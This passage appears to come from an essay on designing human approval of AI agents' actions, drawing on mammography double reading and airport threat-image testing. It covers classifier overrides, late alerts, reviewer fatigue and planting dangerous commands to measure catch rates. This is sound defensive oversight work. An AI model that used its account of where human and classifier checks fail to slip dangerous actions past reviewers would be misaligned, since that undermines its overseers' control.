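Only two people had read each mammogram, so in their later modelling study Gommers and colleagues simulated how other readers would have judged it. Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates lowered the share of healthy women flagged by either reader from 5.76% to 5.51% in England, with no significant change in the share of cancers caught. The other pairing methods did no better than random pairing, and some did worse.

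Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates flags slightly fewer healthy women. The readers raise the same number of false alarms however they are paired, but two readers who raise many are more likely to raise them about the same woman. If two readers have independent false-alarm rates a and b, the probability that at least one of them flags a healthy woman is a + b − ab. Suppose two readers each have a rate of 2% and two others each have a rate of 10%. Matching like with like gives pairs with rates of 3.96% and 19%, an average of 11.48%, while mixing them gives 11.8% for both pairs.

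Choosing skilled reviewers probably matters more than how they are paired. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight Dutch radiologists worked in 28 different pairs, and second readers caught 37 cancers that first readers had missed. Two of the eight, both breast specialists, found 25 of these. If all eight had been equally good and had read equally often, two would have found about nine.

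The English guidance *Breast screening* does not restrict which readers can be paired, but it recommends pairing an inexperienced reader with an experienced one. Teams that approve AI agents' actions could follow the same rule, since they seldom have enough data on each person for a more elaborate one.

### When the checks disagree

The person who gave the agent its task will often want to go ahead with an action the classifier has flagged. Their power to override the flag should depend on what the action could do.

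| Type of action | If the classifier objects and the user wants to proceed |
|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The user decides, and the program logs the decision for later review |
| Irreversible or affecting other people | The program holds the action until another person has judged it |
| Forbidden, such as sending secrets outside | The block stands |

In the example of 10,000 actions, suppose the user upholds 90% of the flags on dangerous actions and wrongly upholds 10% of those on safe ones. The user then releases 179 safe actions and between four and five dangerous ones, or about 40 safe actions for each dangerous one. Letting the user overrule flags is worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous action does less than about 40 times the harm of blocking a safe one. If the user upholds only half of the flags on dangerous actions, that limit falls to about 8 times.

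In auto mode, a mistaken block usually does little harm, and Anthropic estimates that it results in a single retry. This favours letting most blocks stand. But some tasks have no safer method, and a user who cannot overrule a mistaken block may switch to a mode with no checks.

For irreversible actions, the arbitrator should judge the command before learning where the approval and the objection came from. Otherwise they may discount the classifier's objection, as the Stockholm groups apparently discounted the AI's flags. After recording a first opinion, the arbitrator could see the source of the objection and how often that source had been right about planted commands. Neither screening programmes nor software companies appear to have tested this arrangement.

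Holding an action is difficult when nobody is available to approve it. If the classifier repeatedly blocks an agent during an unattended run, Anthropic's design ends the whole process, because there is no screen for asking the user. A less disruptive design would hold only the disputed action and let the agent continue with work that does not depend on it.

Someone other than the user should also review the log of overruled flags. A Dutch supervisor found 19 more cancers by reviewing technologists' warnings that radiologists had not acted on. A weekly review would be too late for a deleted database, so in the table this treatment is only for actions that are easy to undo.

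### An alert after the decision

For actions that are easy to undo, the program could show the classifier's warning only after the user has approved. The warning would describe what the classifier had found, for example that the folder belongs to a colleague, and prompt the user to confirm. German radiologists who saw late alerts of this kind found one cancer for every 11 alerts.

The numbers in the example are similar. If the user refuses half of the flagged dangerous actions and a tenth of the flagged safe ones without seeing the flags, the program shows about 201 alerts, and one in nine concerns a dangerous action. If the alerts changed the user's mind about half of these dangerous actions, the user would refuse 11 more, for a total of 33.

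Users may read the first prompt less carefully if they expect an alert to follow any mistake. They may also take the absence of an alert as proof that an action was safe, although the classifier misses some dangers. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues warn that airport screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may similarly assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted image.

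A team can test whether late alerts help by showing the classifier's objection before the decision for a random half of flagged actions and after it for the rest. The team should keep the alerts rare, as the German programme did.

### Session length and pacing

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change with session length. A limit on prompts per person would fit this finding better than a limit on hours. In the example, a person who sees 244 prompts per 10,000 actions would reach 50 prompts after about 2,050 actions. The program could then send further prompts to a colleague or hold them until the next day.

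The evidence for a limit of exactly 50 is weak because the testers who reached it may have been careless from the start. Planting commands at random points in the session and following the same people throughout would show whether individuals get worse as it goes on.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how baggage screeners' performance changes over time, so the EU's 20-minute limit on their sessions offers little help in designing an approval step. Many airports would find longer sessions more practical.

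Pacing may be easier to improve. The agent could queue non-urgent prompts and continue with other work, so that the user can answer several together at a convenient time. The user would then focus on approvals for a few minutes, as a mammogram reader focuses on images, instead of interrupting other work for each one. The agent would sometimes wait longer for an answer. A queue can also encourage people to approve everything at once, so the program should require a separate decision on each action. Forcing people to wait before they answer is less promising, because it did not reduce misses in experiments on rare targets.

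### Why approval rates are not enough

Companies can easily count how many prompts people approve, but careful judgement and random refusals can produce the same approval rate.

Changes in the approval rate are no more informative. If people went from catching none of the 50 dangerous actions to catching all of them, and refused as many safe ones as before, their approval rate would fall by half a percentage point. A new version of the agent or a different kind of project could easily change the rate by more than that. To measure how many dangerous actions people catch, a team has to plant some, so that it knows in advance which ones they are.

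### Planted cases at airports

Airports have the most experience with planting test items. They typically add a threat image to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When a screener spotted a planted item, the software removed it and the screener inspected the bag again, in case it also held a real threat.

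A useful score needs many tests. Its reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill instead of chance. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many tests has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Specialists recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that takes about 1.7 times as many images, or 159 per screener. Averaged over the four years, the airport needed 125 images per screener for 0.7 and 214 for 0.8.

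Few people who approve agents' actions would see 100 planted commands, because someone who answers 50 prompts a day, 2% of them planted, would need 100 working days to do so. Most teams should therefore combine everyone's results and avoid ranking individuals. If a team catches half of 100 planted commands, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 14% one.

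Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the planted images. The scores can show who is better or whether a group is improving, but they overstate how many real threats people will find.

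Planted images may be easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images where the software had placed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those where it had placed one in a bag.

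A planted command to wipe the whole disk during a formatting task would be just as conspicuous. It would be better to alter one detail of a command the agent might propose, such as the owner of a folder or the destination of an upload. Real incidents are a good source of examples.

### How to plant dangerous commands

A team could adapt Anthropic's method and plant a command by changing only the text of the approval prompt. After the person answers, the program should reveal that the command was planted, then show the real prompt for a fresh decision. Without that second decision, refusing the planted command would also refuse a real action the person had never seen.

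The airport scores counted only detections, because the software had no usable record of false alarms. A team should therefore also plant harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a large folder that the program can rebuild. How often people refuse these would show whether they are recognising danger or just refusing more. Running the same dangerous commands through the classifier would show which ones it allows and how many of those the human reviewers catch.

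Planting cases takes time from real work, and people may resent secret tests or stop trusting the prompts. The hospital study by Evans and colleagues suggests that the programme itself need not be secret. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal final report on it.

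The commands also need regular replacement. Over the four years at the airport, screeners found a growing share of the planted images, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

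### Test sets for approvers

Test sets are easier to organise because people take them outside ordinary work. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes PERFORMS, a scheme that is mandatory for everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK. Twice a year, readers receive 60 cases that include difficult cancers as well as normal and harmless findings. When false alarms were rising in 2021, the organisers added an optional set about features that do not need a recall, and 409 readers took it.

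Readers' test results are somewhat related to their performance in real work. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen and James, 2020) reports that readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. An equivalent test for people who approve agents' actions could contain 60 prompts, including some dangers hidden inside scripts and some safe commands that look destructive. It would identify people who need training before they approve changes to important systems.

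People who take a test know it contains dangers, and the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in ordinary work. A developer could likewise recognise every dangerous command in a test and still approve one while busy with something else. A team that can use only one method should plant dangerous commands in ordinary work rather than run a separate test.
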